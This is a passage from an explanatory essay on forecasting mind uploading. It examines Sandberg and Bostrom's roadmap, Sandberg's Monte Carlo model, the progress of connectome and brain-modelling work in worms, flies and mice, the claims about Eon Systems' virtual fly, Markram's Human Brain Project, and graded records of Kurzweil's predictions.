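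Since then, computing prices have fallen faster than the ordinary trend predicted but more slowly than the corrected supercomputer trend did. Five hundred of the $2,000 graphics cards sold in 2025 would cost $1 million, not counting the equipment needed to connect them, and perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. That is about 30 times what the ordinary trend predicted for 2025 and about an eighth of what the corrected supercomputer trend predicted.

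The table leaves out how fast a computer can move data. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while memory access speed took about 19 years to grow tenfold, but they did not derive a date from this. Zanichelli and colleagues now treat moving data, rather than raw processing power, as the main computing constraint.

All these years are for computers. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no comparable dates for scanning or translation, which is the larger omission. They explained that computers have a mass market to pay for them, while microscopy and neuroscience depend on research grants. Some tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue slices and inferring a cell's behaviour from its image, had few people working on them and were the hardest to forecast. The mid-century date therefore covers only computers, the step with the best data, and the other steps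 could easily finish later.

### When every step has to succeed

If scanning, translation and running each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For the whole project to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 79%. A forecaster who uses the typical date for a single step as the date for uploading will therefore be much too early.

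The chance that all three steps succeed changes if the steps are correlated. If all three depended entirely on one thing, such as whether a government decides to pay for them, they would succeed or fail together and the chance would be 50%. In a more moderate case, good and bad funding are equally likely, and each step has an 80% chance with good funding and a 20% chance with bad funding. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³, or 26%. The chance can also fall below the 12.5% for independent steps if the steps compete for the same money, because success in one then makes failure in another more likely.

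*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a recent memo, describes scanning and making the scan work as "largely independent" challenges, which would favour simply multiplying their probabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom, however, thought that the necessary technologies develop in clusters that support one another. Better microscopes and better image-processing software, for instance, make each other more useful. They also warned that slow progress in one area could reduce funding and demand in others, another form of positive correlation.

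A forecast also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the work. The roadmap breaks its three steps into 20 capabilities. A small task is usually more likely to succeed than a large one, so it would be absurd to give each capability only a 50% chance. If the capabilities were independent, the chance of all 20 succeeding would then be less than one in a million. Even at 97% each, it would be only about 54%, so one neglected difficulty can change the result considerably. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation needs, and that a slow one among the rest could hold everything up. He thinks detailed maps of the technologies can reveal such bottlenecks early, even if the forecast for each technology is imprecise.

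### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated a distribution of dates instead of a single year. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures and drew the following for each:

- the level of detail required, centred on detailed electrophysiology (around level 5) with a spread of about one level, which determines the computing power needed;
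- the money available for computing, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely;
- a curve for future computing power per dollar, fitted to a random sample of historical data and shaped like an S, so that growth eventually stops;
- the year when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at some point in the following 30 years;
- the time from then until a scanner works, typically ten years, with a standard deviation of ten;
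- the time from then until neuroscientists can interpret the scan, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The hardware is ready in the first year when the budget buys enough computing power for the required level of detail. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three steps is finished:

arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

The scanning and neuroscience dates are correlated because both count from the same starting year, but the model omits other connections. A brain that had to be copied protein by protein would surely be harder to scan, interpret and run, but in the model, needing finer detail delays only the hardware. The model therefore probably underestimates how often all three steps would be late together. Sandberg also left out the cost of scanning and electricity, although some of his simulated emulations used more power than the world generated in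 2010.

In the current version of the paper, emulation has a 25% chance of arriving by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080, provided that it ever arrives. The chance before 2040 is 2.4%. The last step to finish is usually scanning or neuroscience if emulation comes early, and computing power if it comes late. One reason is that Sandberg assumed that research would start within 30 years, whereas computing power can take very long to reach a demanding requirement if hardware progress slows. Overall, computing power was last in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

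Which step comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers would already have emulated small animals and would be waiting for computers to become cheap enough for larger ones. If neuroscience is the obstacle, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress. By then computers might be so cheap that someone could run many copies at once for $1 million. In the most extreme futures the number is in the billions or higher, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these.

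### Which version gives which date

People quote different medians from this paper because Sandberg revised it. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 used William Nordhaus's historical data on computing, and version 1.2 used data from Koh and Magee. In an appendix to version 1.2, Sandberg also tries a curve that never levels off.

| Version and curve | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Futures where hardware is never good enough |
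|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1, Nordhaus data, S-shaped | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| 1.2, Koh and Magee data, S-shaped | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| 1.2, appendix, exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | none |

Sarma and colleagues wrongly credit the 2008 roadmap with a probability of about 50% for emulation by 2064. The roadmap gives no probability for its mid-century conclusion, and the figure comes from version 1.2 of the 2014 paper. The figure also excludes the futures in the last column. Including them lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. With the older data, the chance is about 25% by 2059 and never rises above 49%. Sandberg cautioned against treating the 20% as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible, but quoting the median without the condition makes the forecast sound more confident than it was.

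The choice of data also changes which step most often finishes last. With Nordhaus's figures, neuroscience was the last step in 51% of successful futures and hardware in only 32%, so Sandberg's general finding that hardware causes the longest delays is not very secure.

### Hanson's objection to a floor on costs

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about a society of uploads, welcomed the 2014 model but objected to its S-shaped curve for the cost of computing. Commenting on the version with a median of 2059, he pointed out that the cost nears a permanent floor by about 2040, and that in many of the model's futures this floor is too high for emulation. Growing a brain from living tissue would then always be cheaper than running the same computation on a manufactured device. Hanson accepted that physical limits exist and that progress might slow, but he found this result wildly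 implausible. He also complained that the model never lets budgets grow, as if economic growth were going to stop.

Hanson's argument is strong against the claim that hardware might never be good enough. Physics limits how many operations a computer can perform per joule, but it does not determine how much computing a rich society can afford. Sandberg accepted much of this in the appendix that uses the exponential curve, where hardware eventually becomes good enough in every future.

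Removing the floor moved the median from 2064 to 2115, because the exponential follows the slower average growth of the whole historical period, while the S-shaped curve extends the faster growth after 2000 for a while before levelling off. Allowing budgets to grow would make little difference, since a budget growing at 3% a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold, while the roadmap's price trends achieve the same gain in four to six. A forecaster could choose a steeper exponential, but as Sandberg noted, the date would then depend more on scanning and neuroscience, where the evidence is weakest.

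### Recording from a living brain

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked in 2013 whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They identified four technologies that emulation requires, counting the simulated body and environment separately from the computer that runs the brain. The two factors they found most uncertain were the development of tiny probes that could collect data from neurons inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these factors and judged the most likely to be one in which people achieve emulation and use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

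Eth and colleagues chose 2063 as the end of the period they studied, so its closeness to Sandberg's median of 2064 is not evidence that the two forecasts agree. The most likely of four scenarios can also have a probability well below 50%. Their emphasis on probes is more useful, and *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) later returned to it. The roadmap's scan is of a preserved, inactive brain, so researchers would have to infer how a cell behaved when alive from its shape and connections.

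Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop, also thought this was a gap. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said that the paper written for the workshop dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data. It did not explain how to work out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs, which engineers call system identification. The published roadmap does list whether function can be inferred from structure as an open question, and says that if not, a hybrid or entirely new scanning method would be necessary. Recording from living neurons would then become another essential step. In the earlier example, adding a fourth independent step with a 50% chance would halve the chance of success by 2050 to about 6%. More recent work gives recording more attention, and Zanichelli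 and colleagues treat it as one of three main subjects, alongside mapping the brain's wiring and modelling it.

### The level of detail that nobody knows

A model of this kind cannot determine how much detail a faithful emulation needs, and the date depends heavily on that. Going from level 4 to level 9 in the roadmap delays affordable hardware by 44 years on the supercomputer trend and by 77 on the ordinary one. Sandberg centred his random draws on the consensus from an informal poll of participants in the 2007 workshop. Most chose levels 4 to 6, two thought that a coarser model might do, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Running 100,000 simulations adds no evidence about which level is needed. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

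Even a single level can cover very different models. The roadmap's level 5 allows about 10,000 compartments for each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues use five in a moderately complex model of the same general kind. They estimate that modelling a human brain this way would need a computing cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, one of the largest in existence. The 2,000-fold difference in compartments corresponds to between 12 and 21 years on the roadmap's trends.

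The required detail affects scanning too. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a study of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, reports many disagreements about how detailed a scan must be to preserve personal identity. It also notes the criticism that images from the best-known proposal for scanning preserved brains with electron microscopes would contain no molecular information. If an upload needs that information, cheaper computers would not make up for its absence.

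For a similar reason, Sandberg doubted that anyone could reliably estimate how long the neuroscience step would take. Forecasters can estimate the time needed to build a bigger scanner by looking at other large engineering projects, such as sequencing the human genome. They can't choose a good comparison for interpreting the scan until they know what kind of problem it is, and by then most of the wait may be over. Sandberg also didn't estimate the probability that emulation is possible at all.

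Experiments could narrow the range. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed modelling small pieces of nervous tissue at several levels of detail, to see how much can be left out before the behaviour changes. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) likewise proposes using tests of function to decide how closely a model must match the original. The roadmap suggests testing memory directly by training a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. This test requires a working emulation of the animal, so the best evidence about the required detail may arrive only after much of the work is done.

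## Laboratory results compared with the uploading forecasts

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. But laboratories have made enough progress since 2008 for Zanichelli and colleagues to show how quickly brain mapping, recording and modelling are each advancing. Neuroscientists call a complete map of a brain's wiring a connectome.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What the best models do |
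|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several individuals | 50% | Crawl, and zigzag towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing not yet fully checked | 80% | Hold position in moving water |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | 1% | Reproduce feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% | Reproduce activity in a patch of visual cortex |
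| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | Almost none | Run at full size with guessed wiring |

Most of the recording figures come from Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He is a physician who led the work on Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, and he argues for more investment in the field.

The recording figures make progress look greater than it is, because most recordings are too slow to distinguish single nerve impulses, or spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second. The usual method, calcium imaging, makes neurons glow when calcium enters them as they fire, and microscopes typically capture between one and 30 images a second this way. A newer method tracks voltage directly and has captured more than 200 images a second across a quarter to a third of a zebrafish's brain, but the data come from one fish. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that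 researchers can collect data from neurons about a hundred times faster than in 2008. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single spikes.

### The worm, forty years after its map

John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope images. They combined material from five worms. Other groups have since mapped about ten more worms, and any modern laptop can run a model of 300 neurons. The worm is therefore a good test of the step from scanning a brain to running it. If a wiring map and a fast computer were enough, somebody could have emulated a worm long ago.

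The existing models fall well short. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls but cannot react to what it touches, because signals pass only from the nervous system to the body. In BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, signals also pass from the body back to the nervous system. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. Its builders had software adjust the strengths of its synapses, which they had not measured, until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

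Progress has been slow partly because the wiring map leaves out much of what determines a worm's behaviour. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in living worms one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they are not wired to. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no worm model includes them. Even between two worms of the same age, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ. In a 2013 commentary recalled in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann had already asked what information researchers would need beyond the connections themselves.

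Researchers can also ignore the wiring and train a neural network to predict activity from recordings. Such a network is a simulation by the definitions used so far. Simeon and colleagues trained one on data from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take roughly 30 times as much data, or about 8,400 worms.

After forty years there is still no convincing digital worm, which counts against Sandberg and Bostrom's hope that a scan would lead fairly directly to a model. That delay overstates the difficulty, though, because for most of that time nobody had the tools to measure what the map omits. Scientists first used light to switch a worm's neurons on and off in 2005, and few groups have had the money to combine mapping, recording and modelling. Larger animals could also turn out to be easier to model in one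 respect, because many of the worm's neurons use smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and the worm relies heavily on chemical signals outside the synapses.

### Fish with recordings and flies with maps

Researchers who build brain models would like a complete wiring map and a complete recording of neural activity from the same animal. So far, the best recordings come from the larval zebrafish and the best map comes from the fruit fly.

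Young zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can image most of the brain while the fish is alive. A public dataset called ZAPBench contains two hours of activity from about 70,000 neurons in a single fish as it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other sights. The microscope recorded images once a second, about a hundred times too slowly to track the fastest neurons. A team is now mapping the wiring of the same fish, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the result in about a year. Existing fish models are partial. One uses the wiring of 3,000 neurons in the brainstem to predict how strongly different groups of cells respond to eye position. Another steers a robot fish that uses vision to hold its place in flowing water, but each unit in its controller represents a population of neurons.

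Brain activity in flies is hard to record because air-filled tubes run through their brains and scatter light. Mapping their brains has gone much better. In 2018 a person took 11.2 hours on average to trace one neuron through the images. By 2021 software did most of the tracing, and people needed 19 minutes per neuron to correct its mistakes. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium, an international collaboration, published the connectome of an adult female fly's entire brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

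Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in the same year. Each of its 127,400 neurons adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

strength = s × n × W

where s is +1 if the first neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, n is the number of synapses in the map, and W is the same for every connection in the brain. W was the only number the team had to fit. They set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

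The team then tested the model against experiments on real flies, mostly on feeding and cleaning the antennae, and 91% of 164 predictions were correct. This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can reveal a good deal about behaviour. However, the tests covered two circuits that biologists already understood well. The model also has no body and cannot learn, and its neurons are silent unless stimulated.

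### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He gave no source for the percentage, but it matches the result from Shiu's model, which had no body. If the figure comes from there, it does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering and is a co-author of the 2025 survey.

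Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team assembled the fly from published parts. The brain is Shiu's model and the body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation based on an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program converts the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, into movement instructions. The body's movement changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

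| Behaviour | What came from the wiring | What engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Neurons that signal forward speed | A controller trained to imitate how real flies walk |
| Turning | Two types of steering neuron | The rule that converts their activity into a turn |
| Grooming | The path from dusty antennae to the command to groom | The movements of the legs |
| Feeding | The path from taste neurons to a motor neuron for the mouthparts | The link from that neuron to the body |

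In this system the wiring mostly determines what the fly does, and the engineered parts carry it out. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to a nerve cord, roughly the insect's spinal cord, that converts them into movements of each leg. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, because the FlyWire map does not include one. The team set by hand how strongly each stimulus excites the brain and how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. The flickering visual system in the video had little influence on the fly's behaviour, and Eon Systems describes it as "somewhat decorative".

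Critics doubted that the wiring mattered to the result. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a short script could replace the whole brain model and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, suggested in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

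Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington tried something close to that. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Peer reviewers agreed that this undermined the claims about uploading, but criticised the team for not trying a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's wiring. One reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking.

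It is also unclear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the parts using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Eon's account mentions controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. If Eon's account is correct, the sphinx shows that walking is poor evidence for the brain model, but leaves open whether the fly's wiring correctly selected grooming or feeding. Eon could test that by shuffling the wiring and running the simulation again, but it has not published such a test.

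The virtual fly as a whole does not meet the definition of an emulation, because hand-built controllers replace the causes of most of its movements. The brain model comes closer, since it contains just over 90% of the neurons in the FlyWire map and reproduces some of the brain's internal causes at a very coarse level. Of the seven requirements Schons lists for a faithful emulation, Eon's fly has a wiring diagram, millisecond timing inside the brain model and a partial virtual body. It lacks varied cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons with internal structure and chemical signals that adjust the whole system.

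Eon's fly has even less claim to be an upload. Real flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, and Eon did not show that its fly shared any habit of the fly whose brain supplied the map. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports Andregg's reply that uploading comes in different levels. The essay points out that by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is every other model that uses real wiring. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model".

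A newer map could remove one of these obstacles. The Janelia Research Campus's connectome of a male fly covers about 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, so a model could in principle follow a command from the brain to the neurons that move the legs. After its release, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and controlling robots. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind them and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the best-known demo said it had been trained on a single piece of music and could not play others.

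### What a map of a mouse brain would cost

The 2008 roadmap's dates imply that a simple mammal, most likely a mouse, will be emulated by roughly the 2030s. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and most of its neurons still need checking. Teams are now working on pieces ten times as large. The best-known detailed model, from 2020, covers about 52,000 neurons in the visual cortex, with wiring inferred from various experiments.

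*Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Schons, gives two very different estimates of the cost of mapping the whole brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that the project would take up to 17 years. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading, in which people check the traced neurons, would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now believes about five years and $100 million would be enough.

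He bases this on three advances. Researchers can soak brain tissue in a gel that swells it to 20 times its normal size, making the connections visible under ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, has developed protein labels that give neurons different colours, which makes it easier to tell which fragments belong together. Google's PATHFINDER software traces neurons so accurately that proofreading is much faster.

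Divided among 70 million neurons, Wellcome's estimate is about $100 to $300 per neuron and Schons's is $1.43. His own guide puts the current cost for mice at more than $1,000, so he is assuming that the price will fall about 700-fold. At the speed he quotes for PATHFINDER, 67,200 cubic microns an hour, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work at $20 each, proofreading alone would cost about $150 million, so the coloured labels would have to eliminate much of that work. Researchers have demonstrated these techniques separately, in small samples, but nobody has yet combined them on a whole mouse brain.

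Wellcome's proofreading figure is probably too high now, because better software has removed much of the labour it was meant to cover. Zanichelli and colleagues think proofreading now costs about as much as imaging, which would give a total of $400–600 million using Wellcome's imaging figure. That seems more cautious than Schons's estimate, which depends on everything working together at full scale. Schons's schedule would still allow a mouse map in the early 2030s if it were funded soon. On Wellcome's schedule, a project that began in 2023 might have finished as late as 2040, and the modelling would come after that.

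Extending cost trends to humans gives very different dates. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work, halving about every five years since 1986. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron, roughly 86,000 times lower than the current cost for mice, and reaching it at that rate would take nearly 90 years. But the labour needed to trace a fly neuron fell 35-fold between 2018 and 2021, and if costs kept falling that fast, they would reach the target in about ten years. The slow trend is based on a handful of projects in different animals, while the fast one covers only labour and reflects a one-time switch from manual tracing to software.

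### Markram's ten-year promise

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years, a period that ended in 2019. Since 2005 he had led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, an attempt to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union chose a larger version of his plan, the Human Brain Project, as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

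In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission objecting to the project, and several hundred more signed later. They wrote that the project's approach was too narrow and that the project ran a significant risk of failing to meet its goals. They also criticised its management, which had just dropped a group of cognitive neuroscientists from its core plans. They threatened a boycott unless the Commission arranged an independent review. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project replaced its leadership and turned towards building shared databases and software.

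When the Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million, it had produced detailed atlases of the human brain and a research platform called EBRAINS, but not a simulated human brain. The largest of Blue Brain's partial rat brain models that Schons mentions has 4.2 million neurons, about one twenty-thousandth of the number in a human brain. Schons says that several of the original goals "proved harder to reach than expected", while a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project.

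Markram's forecast was wrong by any reasonable standard. It gave an event and a date, though no probability, and the date passed in 2019. Counting the ten years from 2013, when he had the money, moves the date to 2023 but gives the same result. In his defence, after 2015 the project no longer spent its money mainly on his plan. The letter's warning about failure was accurate, but it also helped to bring about this change of goals, so neither side's record settles whether the original plan could have worked with full support. That is unlikely, because nobody had a wiring map of any mammal's brain, and the modellers would have had to infer nearly all of the connections from general rules.

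In 2024, five years after the date Markram had forecast for a simulated human brain, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors at a 120th of natural speed, for five minutes of simulated time. According to Asimov Press, the team had estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and had given each neuron only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model contained hardly any of the detail that makes one brain different from another, so its number of neurons is a poor guide to how close human emulation is.

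Better maps would supply some of that detail, but recordings probably will not. Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if at all, and a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose using small animals to work out the rules by which a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. Schons finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. His forecast, like the roadmap's mid-century date, assumes that such rules exist and carry over from fish and flies to people. The first serious test could come from the ZAPBench zebrafish. Once its wiring map is complete, researchers can check whether a model built from the map predicts the activity they recorded while the fish was alive.

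## Scored records of past predictions

One failed forecast, such as Markram's, is too little to judge a forecaster by. Kurzweil offers a much larger sample. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and several people have graded its predictions for the first two of those years. Their grades differ widely, so their grading methods matter.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

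Kurzweil was the first to grade his own predictions. In early 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in one of his books and said that 102 were right or nearly right. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he had listed 147 predictions from the same book and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, a figure his admirers still quote.

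Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, divided the book's predictions into 172 statements and asked two groups of outside volunteers to grade them. The volunteers used a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results, and a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, gives the rules. Kurzweil's predictions were allowed two extra years, to the end of 2011, to come true. Volunteers had to read each statement as a reader in 1999 would have, and could not give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. They did not mark down obvious predictions.

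| Who graded | Statements | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

The two outside groups' assessments may differ partly because of their instructions. Armstrong gave each of his nine volunteers the statements in random order and told them to judge each one separately. The Youtopia volunteers had neither rule, so they could choose which statements to mark, and one failed prediction could lower their opinion of the next. They also made only 204 assessments, compared with 531 by the nine.

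Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30% accuracy was far better than chance, but admitted this was a subjective impression, and readers objected that nobody knew what chance would be. Random statements about the future would nearly all be false, and anyone who followed the news in 1999 could have done better. A fair comparison would need a record of which of Kurzweil's predictions ordinary people believed in 1999. One reader remembered marking up a copy of the book this way at school and offered to look for it.

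Kurzweil sounded confident but gave no probabilities, so he has no Brier score. Excluding undecided ratings, 48% of the ratings from Armstrong's volunteers were "true" or "weakly true". If Kurzweil had given every statement a 90% chance and 48% had come true, his average Brier score would be about 0.43, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

### One prediction, several scores

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes, and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as rings and earrings. He graded this prediction correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves, processors in hearing aids and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He is right if a phone in a pocket counts as a computer embedded in clothing. But a reader in 1999 would more likely have imagined computers built into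 the garment, and although a few such products existed in 2009, they were not common.

The score also depends on whether the grader counts the sentence as one prediction or two. Nobody disputes that computers came in many sizes and shapes, so a grader who splits the sentence gives Kurzweil one out of two. A strict grader who treats it as a single prediction marks it false.

Dividing predictions can also lower a score. Suppose a forecaster makes eight separate predictions that come true, and four that fail because they all depend on one invention that never appears. Counting the four as one failure gives 8 out of 9, or 89%. Counting them separately gives 8 out of 12, or 67%. Dividing had the opposite effect when Armstrong's volunteers assessed Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer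 marked the first half false and the second half true, which earned Kurzweil half marks, but complained that the second half was trivial.

Armstrong had earlier graded ten randomly chosen Kurzweil predictions himself and found five at least partly true. Another reader graded the same ten and counted only one or two as correct, because he or she required every part of a prediction to be right. Both had the same facts available, but the gap between their scores is as large as most of the differences between futurists that anyone might want to measure.

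### Rennie's criticism and Kurzweil's defence

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, thought Kurzweil's predictions were too slippery to grade. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he recalled Kurzweil telling a conference in 2005 that computers would be so small by 2010 that they would disappear. Taken literally, the prediction failed. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would do more of what computers did, it was already true in 2005, when smartphones were on sale and some of his audience probably owned one.

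Rennie also questioned how original the successes were. Kurzweil's 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, predicted that portable computers would connect people to networks of libraries and information services. The French were already using almost three million home terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and Rennie thought the prediction owed as much to ideas already in circulation as to foresight. This is a fair point about Kurzweil's skill, but it does not make the prediction less accurate. The same book also predicted a clear event with a date, that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997.

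Kurzweil's main complaint was that critics pick out a few failures and ignore more than a hundred successes. That is a good objection to the blogger who had listed seven apparent misses, and to Rennie, who discussed perhaps a dozen predictions. It has no force against Armstrong, who started from the whole list. (Kurzweil also made much of Rennie's use of the word "foolproof". The magazine later admitted that one of its editors had inserted it.)

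Kurzweil defends some of his predictions better than others. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he marked this as true because makers of image sensors and some other components already stacked their circuits. Rennie replied by citing a market survey that forecast such chips would make up only about 6% of the non-memory market by 2015. Kurzweil's own essay quotes a similar 6% forecast, for the whole semiconductor market, a few lines after insisting that the prediction is not false. He had a stronger case for his prediction that drones would dominate warfare. By 2010 they were central to the American campaign in Pakistan, though not to war in general.

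Kurzweil also argued that a prediction that comes true a few years late is still essentially right. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 million billion operations a second by 2009, and IBM expected one to begin operating in 2012. One critic called this prediction "wildly" wrong, which Kurzweil thought absurd because sceptics had been saying that his predictions were off by decades or would never come true. He also cited his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil thinks his view of the future will have been essentially correct.

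This is reasonable for judging whether something will happen at all, but much less so for judging when, and Kurzweil claims that trends in information technology are precise enough to forecast. He says he took up forecasting because inventions usually fail through bad timing. Rennie pointed out that anyone who launched a product in the 2000s based on Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could have been in trouble. Three years also makes a big difference when growth is exponential. The fastest supercomputer in late 2010 was nearly eight times slower than the one Kurzweil had predicted for 2009.

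### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the chapter on 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned marks, and most of them marked every statement. He told them to judge the statements against the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic. According to the technology news site Slashdot, they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecidable, 15% weakly false and 52% false. (These add up to 101% because of rounding.) The share rated at least weakly true was 24% for these twenty-year predictions, down from 42% for the ten-year ones. The two sets had different graders, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

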